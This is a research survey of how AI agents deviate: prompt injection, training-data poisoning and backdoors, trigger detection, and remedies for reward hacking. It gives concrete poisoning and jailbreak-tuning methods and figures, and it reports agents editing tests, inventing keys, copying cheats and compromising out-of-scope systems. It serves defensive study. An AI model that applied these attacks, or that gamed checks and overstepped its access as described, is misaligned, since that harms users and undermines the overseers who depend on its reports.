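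*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) makes a philosophical argument that fine-tuning models to be helpful, honest and harmless only reinforces shallow tendencies to respond well to certain prompts. On this view, it doesn't give them the ability to reason about what to do when these norms conflict. An attacker can therefore exploit a conflict, for example by making a harmful request look like a chance to be helpful. Millière is writing about users who attack a model directly, but his argument seems to apply to planted text as well, where following a helpful-looking instruction conflicts with serving the user.

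The two answers are compatible if "follow the instructions in the text" is a proxy goal. Suppose that almost all instructions in training come from people the model ought to obey. Following those instructions then earns the same reward as doing what the user wants, and the two goals lead to different behaviour only when a stranger writes some of the text. On this interpretation, prompt injection is goal misgeneralisation, and an attacker can plant instructions as easily as the experimenters moved the yellow gem in the maze. The interpretation fits less well where developers have trained a model on hostile text, because the reward then distinguishes between the two goals.

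Other hijackings look more like factual mistakes than changes of goal. The agent that obeyed someone posing as its owner may have been trying to serve its real owner all along. That explanation fits the constitution case less well, because the agent had written the constitution with someone who was not its owner and still treated later changes to it as binding.

None of the attacks described here requires the agent to have cheated before, but one uses an excuse that agents have also made for themselves. The most widely successful template in Dziemian and colleagues' competition presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. In 2026, some agents convinced themselves that they were in a simulation before attacking real companies. A model that readily accepts this excuse for its own overreach might also accept it from an attacker, but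 the competition didn't test this.

The choice of description affects the remedy. Better training could help if the model has learned the wrong proxy, but an agent that was deceived needs a reliable way to check who its instructions come from. Even an agent that obeyed only its user would remain vulnerable to false information. If the attacker's review contained false claims about the London hotels rather than instructions, the assistant could still pick a bad one.

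### How tools and memory increase the damage

An agent's tools limit what an attacker can do with it. A hijacked chatbot without tools can mislead its user, but one connected to a bank account can send money. CAISI's five attacker tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and it warns that an average success rate doesn't show how much the tasks differ in harm. Running the malicious program often succeeded, and it was one of the most dangerous tasks because an attacker who can run a program on the user's computer can then launch conventional attacks without the agent.

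Memory can make a hijacking last. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a model might copy an injection into its own stored notes and so carry it into later sessions. The constitution worked in much the same way. OpenClaw feeds an agent's memory back to the model, so ending the conversation would not have removed the saved link. The researcher could change the agent's orders by editing a web document. The agent also passed the link on. Greshake and colleagues had expected injections to spread between AI systems this way, like a computer worm.

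An agent's persistence probably also makes a hijacking more harmful. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker may only need to state a goal, since the model can work out the steps. An agent that keeps trying for hours when its user's task looks impossible might do the same for an attacker. The measured rates would not show this, because they cover only whether a hijacking succeeded, not how far the agent then went. Attackers can also be AI agents, like those that planted instructions for other AI tools in July 2026.

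### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is a detector, a separate program that looks for injections in the material an agent reads. In AgentDojo, adding one reduced the success rate of attacks to 8%. Those attacks were general-purpose and not designed to evade the detector, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted got past defences that had previously reported an attack success rate of zero. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested five lightweight defences on small open models. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts full of reasoning consistently got past them. These models had no tools, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents.

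Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If one document in 10,000 is hostile, the detector will flag about 200 harmless documents for each hostile one it checks. A company that blocked every flagged document would lose a lot of useful material, and a person reviewing them all might soon stop paying attention.

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source, with the company's first, the user's second and anything in a web page or file last. Dziemian and colleagues think differences in training explain resistance better than differences in capability. Their competition included SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection, but the Claude and GPT models resisted attacks better. The competition didn't include the same model without that training, so its results don't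 show how much the training helped.

A strict ranking makes an agent less useful, because people often want it to follow instructions that somebody else wrote. For example, a user may ask a coding agent to install a program by following the guide that comes with it. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer test, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignored all such instructions could fail some legitimate tasks. The model also has to identify the source of an instruction correctly, which the agent with the false owner failed to do.

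A more fundamental approach is to separate planning from untrusted text. One component receives only the user's request and writes the plan. For the travel assistant, the plan might be to search for hotels in London and book the cheapest one with a high enough rating. Another component reads the search results but can return only names, prices and ratings. The review could still contain an order to book in Paris, but it could not add a step to the plan. An attacker would gain little by rewording the order, because this defence does not depend on recognising it as hostile.

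Writing the plan in advance protects its steps but not the information used in them. One of AgentDojo's tasks is to invite a woman named Dora to a chat service using the email address on her website. An attacker who controls the website can supply a different address, and the agent will follow its original plan and invite the wrong person. Planning in advance also rules out some useful work, because an agent can't write its whole plan beforehand if the user asks it to deal with whatever is in today's emails, or to find out why a program crashes and fix it.

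The remaining approach is to limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. Shapira and colleagues mention Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities in a session unless a person supervises it: reading untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An attacker might still hijack an unsupervised agent that reads strangers' emails and the user's private files, but the agent would have no way to send those files out.

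The travel assistant needs all three abilities, because it reads reviews, holds the user's payment details and makes bookings. Under the rule, a person would have to supervise it, for example by approving each booking. Supervision takes time, and it works only if the person sees the actual command with the hotel, city and price. The assistant's summary would not be enough, because a hijacked agent may describe the London booking and leave out the one in Paris.

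## Can an attacker plant a deviation in advance?

An attacker can plant a deviation in a model before anyone uses it, and researchers have done so at each main stage of training. Planted behaviour can be harder to catch than prompt injection, because the agent's input may contain no hostile instruction. The amount of poisoned data the attacker needs and how much of the effect survives later training both depend heavily on the behaviour.

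### Three points of entry

Pretraining, the first and largest round of a language model's training, uses text that developers gather mostly from the public web. This route requires the least access because anyone can publish text on the web, without contacting the developer or knowing anything about the model. However, an attacker can't choose which pages the developer collects or what the filters remove.

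Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, and developers usually select it themselves. An attacker could try to contribute to that data, for instance by working as a contractor who writes examples. An attacker can also upload examples to a company's fine-tuning service and receive an altered copy of its model, or fine-tune an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, and offer the result for download. Attackers who use a fine-tuning service usually want to misuse the altered model themselves, while those who publish one want to harm whoever installs it.

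In reinforcement learning, the attacker has to influence the rewards or what the system observes as it learns. Developers often base a language model's rewards on people's judgements. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites backdoor attacks by Rando and Tramèr that corrupted the data on those judgements. Tretschk and colleagues, whose own attack on Pong planted nothing in the agent, describe a method by Behzadan and colleagues that alters what a game-playing agent sees during training, so that it learns to pursue the attacker's reward.

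Outsiders rarely have this kind of access to training, but they may gain more when agents learn on connected machines. During training in 2026, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on a shared service. An outsider who could reach such a service might be able to influence training in the same way.

### A fixed number of documents

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so the attacker would have to write more text for each new generation, which would eventually become impractical. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested the assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after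 a trigger phrase, which does little harm and is easy to measure during pretraining.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

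The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or word fragments), so 250 of them contained 420,000. The main runs used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, which is 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The poisoned shares were therefore

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model, and 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest.

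If the largest model had required the same 0.0035% share, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents instead of 250. A 0.1% share would have required about 155,000.

A larger model sees more clean text, which should dilute the poisoned examples, but it also needs fewer examples to learn. These two effects seem to roughly cancel out. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. When they packed more poisoned examples into each training step, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that a model has to go through a certain number of updates on poisoned data, however much clean data comes in between.

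Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The experiments did not show whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the English–German backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than leading models.

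### From web pages to training data

The 250 documents also have to reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text planted in public comments would do so. The researchers simulated the planting on stored copies of web pages, to avoid affecting real sites. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages, 71.9% of the planted text survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible. Planting text in online advertisements failed, because their contents did not appear in the text that crawlers collect.

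They also tested having a language model rewrite the collected text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. It would therefore probably block the behaviour studied in the 250-document result, and that result is weaker evidence about poison that reads like ordinary writing.

A developer can't always find poisoned training data by searching for the trigger. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give secret responses to secret prompts, though neither appeared anywhere in the training text. They did this by adding other text, optimised for the purpose, which made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They wanted the owner of a dataset to be able to use the secret to prove that somebody had trained on it, but an attacker who achieved the same effect would leave no trigger in the data for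 a filter to find.

### Poison that makes an agent act

A backdoor that makes an agent run a command is more dangerous than one that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens that included poisoned data, then used clean data to train them as command-line agents. When the trigger was present, the agents could run a command that downloaded and started a program the attacker chose.

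The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was ordinary text, a company's name in a file's location, which the victim's own request could contain. The ordinary trigger also worked with file locations that were not in the poisoned documents.

| Experiment | Poisoned text | Behaviour and trigger | Result |
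|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 420,000 tokens | Gibberish, trigger phrase | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | About 100 million tokens | Attacker's command, ordinary text | 92.7% of prompts within 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | About 100 million tokens | Attacker's command, rare string | 10.5% of prompts within 32 tries |
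| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 tokens | Attacker's command, rare string | 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. They argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%.

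The experiment in the last row used about as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues did, but had much less effect. The comparison is rough, because the models in that row also went through later training and had a harder behaviour to learn. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that 250 documents could make an agent attack its user.

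Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also scored about as well as clean models on capability tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no warning.

The 2026 experiments produced conflicting results on the effect of model size. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate of Hu and colleagues' attack rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, and larger models kept less of the effect after instruction training, with about 40% remaining at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. One possible reason for the difference is that the planted preference had no trigger, so it was active throughout the later training. Hu and colleagues' clean data never contained the trigger, so the models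 had little occasion to unlearn the response.

### Fine-tuning that makes a model easier to attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to be especially susceptible to particular jailbreaks. They used the fine-tuning services available for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The main experiments used 100 harmful examples, about 2% of the training set.

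The researchers scored answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The most effective version of the attack raised the score of every fully tested model to nearly 1. The moderation systems on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not prevent this. The average job cost about $50. In tests on small open models, as few as ten harmful examples could almost eliminate refusals.

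Backdoors made some of the attacks stronger as well as harder to notice. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples alone produced a score of about 0.35. Adding an innocent-looking style instruction in both training and later requests at least doubled that score.

This attack gives the attacker a harmful copy of the model and leaves the company's original unchanged, so other customers are at risk only from what the attacker does with the copy. The models are also old by 2026 standards, although Murphy and colleagues found that newer models were sometimes more vulnerable than older ones.

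Jailbreaks that worked better on the unaltered models also tended to work better after fine-tuning, which suggests that an existing weakness can help an attacker create a worse one. The correlation rests on few data points. The weakness was also susceptibility to hostile prompts, so the result does not show that a model that cheats on its tasks is easier to poison.

### Backdoors that survive later training

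*Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made the persistence of backdoors a prominent concern. According to *SilentCall* (2026), Hubinger's models produced harmful text in response to cues such as the stated year, and continued to do so after safety training. The training included fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors themselves after pretraining, so their work doesn't show that an outsider could plant one through the web.

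*SilentCall* applies the idea to an open-weight agent that uses tools. The backdoor was active only when the system date was in 2026. The agent then made an extra call that sent out credentials, but its reply to the user stayed the same. Tests run in 2025 would have missed the backdoor unless the tester changed the date.

Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor when the defender doesn't know its trigger. The defender first installs a second, known backdoor, then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. Across 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B agents, installing the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. In other cases, the original backdoor survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action.

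The second step removed most of what was left, and in 35 of 40 cases the original backdoor then succeeded less than 5% of the time. Planting up to four backdoors together made them harder to remove, and the first step erased only about 36% of those.

These results are more encouraging than those in *Sleeper Agents*, but they come from one fairly small model and from backdoors not designed to resist removal. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the network's internal activity after the harmful behaviour stopped.

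### The search for a trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a backdoor scanner for open-weight language models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner extracts text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. It can be used without knowing what the backdoor does, but it does not work on proprietary models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the best method that runs the suspect model detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents without a false alarm.

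Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's internal numbers with those of the trusted model it came from, without running the suspect model. It looks for words on which the changes act unusually strongly, using a few harmless fine-tuned versions as a baseline for normal changes. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked candidate out of tens of thousands was part of the real trigger. But Khilar also designed attacks against the method. One defeated it in all 16 models tested, and another defeated it in all eight models tested without weakening the backdoor at all.

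A tester who comes close to finding a trigger may still be unable to demonstrate harm. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker for deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, which would have given a tester a good clue, but none of them produced the planted output.

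*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, for certain kinds of model, that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored version that no practical test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. Khilar points out that such proofs assume the attacker constructs the model's internal numbers. An attacker who can only contribute training data has much less control.

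*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get the same protection, because if a model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender can too. The defender needs the model's internal numbers and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. Few defenders would have such a collection, so the result shows only that recovery is possible in principle.

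### Planted and natural deviation compared

A model learns to connect a cue with a behaviour from misleading training examples in the same way whether an attacker planted them or a developer overlooked them. The maze agent went to the corner because the cheese had usually been there during training, and a poisoned agent runs a command because its training text connected that command with a trigger. Some deviations that nobody planted also have triggers. Mention of a fishing trip, for example, set off misaligned answers in the model trained partly on poisonous recipes.

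It is less clear how similar planted and natural deviations are inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with backdoors that switched their language, and found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response. Huang and colleagues also stopped an agent's harmful action while it still recognised the trigger. In models that had become broadly misaligned, researchers likewise found features that controlled the misaligned behaviour. But these experiments used different models and methods, so they cannot show whether the two kinds of deviation work the same way.

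Planted faults differ from natural ones in how often they appear and who can exploit them. A natural proxy goal usually depends on something common in training, so varied tests have a reasonable chance of exposing it, whereas an attacker can choose a trigger that no tester would think to type. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* notes that anyone might find and exploit a natural weakness, while the backdoors it constructs require a secret key. With ordinary data poisoning, the secret may be just a phrase, and anyone who learns it can use the backdoor.

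A finished model often contains too little evidence to tell a planted deviation from an accidental one. Microsoft acknowledges that either malicious activity or a benign failure could produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. A scanner can show that a model behaves differently after a certain phrase, but not who caused it. Some behaviour is hard to explain as an accident, such as an agent contacting a stranger's server after reading a string found in no ordinary text. But an agent that writes slightly weaker code in one kind of project may just have learned from bad examples. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned about subtle faults of this kind, but they did not test whether an attacker could plant them through pretraining.

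Training records could provide better evidence, because they may show where the relevant examples came from and whether someone inserted them together. But the developer may not have kept those records, and a person who downloads an open-weight model usually receives only the model.

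## What reduces deviation and exposure, and by how much?

Developers can make deviations rarer or less harmful without knowing what caused them. The largest measured reductions come from clearer instructions and from giving an agent a way to report that its task is broken. Few experiments measure the effect of limiting what an agent can access, but unlike a better objective, such limits also restrain an attacker who has taken control of the agent.

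### Repairing tasks and graders

Agents cheat most on tasks they cannot complete honestly, so the most direct remedy is to repair or remove those tasks. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. Across eight models, agents cheated in 23.6% of runs on these problems, compared with close to zero on nine other problems with sound tests. Because the two sets contained different problems, the comparison only suggests how much repairing the tests would reduce cheating.

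Broken tasks are difficult to find. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task has an intended solution. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, but has not published any measurement of their effect. A task that no model has solved may be hard rather than broken, so if OpenAI removed all 198 unsolved tasks from ExploitGym, it would lose the ones most likely to show that a new model is more capable.

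Developers can also close loopholes in the program that scores an agent's work (the grader) and in the machine where the agent works. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists loopholes its developers found while training coding agents.

| Loophole | How often agents used it before the fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the project's history, which can contain the answer | 4.6 to 20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
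| Editing the tests | 2.4 to 19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| Downloading the published repair | 1.9% | Block outside connections |

These rates measure how much cheating there was to prevent, so they don't show how much the fixes reduced it. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), such fixes reduce what agents gain from several known loopholes but are not enough on their own, because models may find unanticipated shortcuts as they improve.

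When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, cheating on their impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored their performance on the solvable tasks. This restriction worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Agents could still cheat by writing code that recognised a test's input.

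Stricter tests do not necessarily change what a model learns. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 programming tasks. One set had extra tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong repairs that had previously passed. The model's training reward on this set was 13 points lower. But adding the same tests when scoring a model trained without them lowered its reward by about as much. The lower reward therefore seems to reflect stricter scoring, with little change in the code the model wrote.

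### Rewarding an honest report of failure

On an impossible task, an agent that earns reward only for passing can gain nothing by being honest. Developers could change this by also rewarding a correct report that the task is broken. Suppose a passing test earns 1, a correct report earns r, and a cheat passes with probability c. If the agent thinks there is a probability b that the task is broken, reporting pays better than cheating only if

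b × r > c.

With r = 1 and a cheat that works 60% of the time, the agent has to be more than 60% sure that the task is broken before reporting it has a higher expected reward than cheating. If the cheat always works, no reward of 1 or less is enough to make reporting the better choice, so developers still have to close loopholes. They also need to know which tasks are broken, because rewarding every report would teach the agent to give up on hard tasks.

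OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but it does not report a measured effect. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that models' willingness to disclose failure was unstable under reinforcement learning that rewards only verified success, so honest reporting may also need continued reward.

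The evidence is better on giving agents a way to report problems while they work, which requires no retraining. Gomez gave agents a tool for reporting a suspected fault to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both. Each condition had 360 runs on the nine faulty problems.

| What the agent received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One line in the prompt against cheating | 16.9% |
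| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models never cheated. The two Gemini models did all the remaining cheating, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with only the policy or only the tool than with neither. The reports were nearly always accurate, so developers could use them to find and repair faulty tests. However, nine problems are a small sample, and the baseline cheating rate ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across them. Gomez also excluded six models that rarely cheated in screening, so 23.6% overstates how often a typical model would cheat on these problems.

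A smaller study also suggests that a rule against cheating works best when agents can stop and report a problem. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, asked agents to set up software that needed a package they could not legitimately obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent cheated by writing a fake package or changing the tests. In one existing harness, Qwen3.5-Plus cheated in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with one. Matter then built a simpler harness with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. In 16 runs with this harness, Matter found no cheating by either Qwen3.5-Plus or GPT-5.6 Luna.

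Zero in 16 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. In a second existing harness, the remedy worked only after Matter replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.

### Permission to cheat during training

Inoculation prompting aims to prevent cheating in training from leading to other bad behaviour. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. One prompt used by Jose and Stastny includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still earns reward for cheating and still learns to do it, but it is following its instructions. Because permitted cheating suggests only that the assistant is obedient, rewarding it should do less to strengthen a malicious character than rewarding forbidden cheating, which suggests dishonesty.

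Inoculation worked in Jose and Stastny's experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. Over five training runs per condition, the inoculated models learned to cheat but scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes in the training tasks also kept misalignment low. Yudelson and Ivanov report that Anthropic had previously found that both measures, as well as varied safety training, worked on its own models.

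The UK AI Security Institute's results are less favourable. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times with different additions to the prompt, some forbidding cheating and others permitting or requesting it. The model learned to cheat in every run, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. It disrupted the monitor and framed a colleague most often with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce such behaviour.

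Each prompt had only one training run, though, and cheating caused little misalignment in this model at the training settings used, so inoculation had little to prevent. Jose and Stastny's experiment is the better test because cheating had a clear effect and they repeated each condition, but it covers only one model and one set of programming tasks.

Even where inoculation works, the finished model may still cheat, and permission to cheat can make it learn to do so faster. The method also requires developers to control the training prompts. Jose and Stastny tried giving the model the same message beforehand, through documents, but this made misalignment worse.

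The reverse method forbids cheating during training while still rewarding it. Yudelson and Ivanov added such warnings during training. After about 50 training steps with them, the model cheated slightly more on ImpossibleBench but otherwise behaved as before. The models had shown no wider misalignment beforehand, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether permitting cheating would have helped them. But it suggests that a ban in the prompt has little lasting effect if the reward contradicts it.

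Giving a model good values first does not solve the problem either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS 20b to have a particular character, then trained them on coding tasks with loopholes, and they still learned to cheat.

These methods address faulty rewards. When the reward is correct but a model has learned the wrong goal, regret-based training has worked in small grid worlds, though it needs a good estimate of the best possible score.

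### Stating the limits

Instructions are the easiest thing to change. In the scenarios where GPT-6 Astra most often attempted supply-chain attacks, adding one sentence about scope cut the rate of attempts from 52% to 8%. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI created a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. It reports that using the prompt and harness of its Codex product, instead of the lighter prompts it uses in research, could cut that rate by more than 99%.

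OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it designed and ran the test itself. It gives the relative reduction without the underlying rates or the number of runs. It also changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result does not show which mattered. Even a hundredfold reduction could leave many attacks in large-scale testing. If the original rate were 20%, 10,000 runs with the new prompt and harness would still include about 20 attacks.

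How well a ban on cheating works may depend on the rest of the instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them to cheat, and 4 of 68 cheated. In another group, the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated. The added sentence did not permit cheating, and a harness designer might well include it to describe the process.

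Telling agents in general terms to do valid work seems to help less than setting specific limits. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, such as test data that overlapped with the training data. An instruction about validity reduced the cheating rate, which was above 50%, by only 6.2 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

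Suppose the coding agent's account can read one project, write to a test database, and do nothing else. If the agent tries to use the customer database to finish its repair, the request fails. It also fails if an attacker has hijacked the agent through a line hidden in a file, or if a backdoor causes the request, because the database checks the account's permissions and not the reason for the request. A better objective makes the agent less likely to overstep on its own, but gives little protection once someone else is directing it.

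Least privilege means giving each account only the access its task requires. OpenAI describes it as one of the basics of security, along with isolation and strong authentication, and warns against assuming that any single control will hold. Many of its agents had used the same credential for the shared software service. Agents that share a credential all have whatever access it provides, and the company cannot withdraw that access from just one of them.

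On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed that credential from new research work and made other repairs, but agents reached the internet again by July 8. Its broader restrictions now require high-risk code to run on isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. That code can reach online material only through a restricted service that keeps stored copies. OpenAI has not published measurements of how much these changes help.

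Credentials that expire quickly would also limit harm. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that agents found in a public dataset still worked, and on July 9 agents obtained access, valid for a year, to OpenAI's shared service. A credential that lasts an hour is useless to anyone who finds it in a log the next day. Quick expiry helps less against someone who holds a signing key, because they can create new credentials until the owner replaces the key.

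AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It will now require a reason each time it does so, and it plans finer controls on what agents can reach. It says good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". No agent in its exercise tried to break out of the isolated machines, so withholding internet access would probably have prevented the 19 actions against real people and organisations, though it would also have made the test less realistic.

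The effect of separating agents is easier to measure. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, including teams whose members could see one another's submitted code. In teams running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the tests had accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, so labelling bad work is a poor substitute for hiding it. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

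Starting a new agent for each task also reduced cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

Teams that need to share work can use warnings or notes instead. With one cheating agent in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. A note in the record that the test was faulty cut copying by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%, but helped much less with GPT-5.6 Luna.

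Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates do not apply to ordinary teamwork. The experiments also did not include an attacker. But separating agents should also make it harder for an attacker who controls one to influence the others, as an intruder might have done through OpenAI's message board.

### The cost to usefulness

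Customers want agents that keep trying and find ways around obstacles. OpenAI says that persistence is crucial for solving complex tasks and that users sometimes want a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise in training.

Matter's experiments show how similar wanted and unwanted behaviour can be. Matter removed a necessary component from three real software projects, and the agent found the missing part in public sources each time. A fourth project needed an unavailable secret key. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test to match. Cutting off the agent's internet access would have prevented the three good repairs but not the invented key.

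The effect on performance depends on the safeguard. Hiding tests reduced honest performance in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, but Gomez found no detectable loss from combining the policy with the reporting tool. Agents solved 50.6% of the problems without them and 52.5% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 9.2, so a modest loss is still possible. Agents did not seem to use reporting a fault as an excuse to give up, since the model that most often reported faults worked longer in the runs where it did so.

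When evaluators test for dangerous abilities, they may underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the same model if they make the agent give up early or remove its tools. They can instead let the agent persist but confine it to systems where it can do little harm. Confinement also suits a coding agent that repairs a copy of a program for a person to inspect. It is less suitable for an assistant that sends emails or makes payments, because the access the assistant needs for its job also makes its mistakes harmful.
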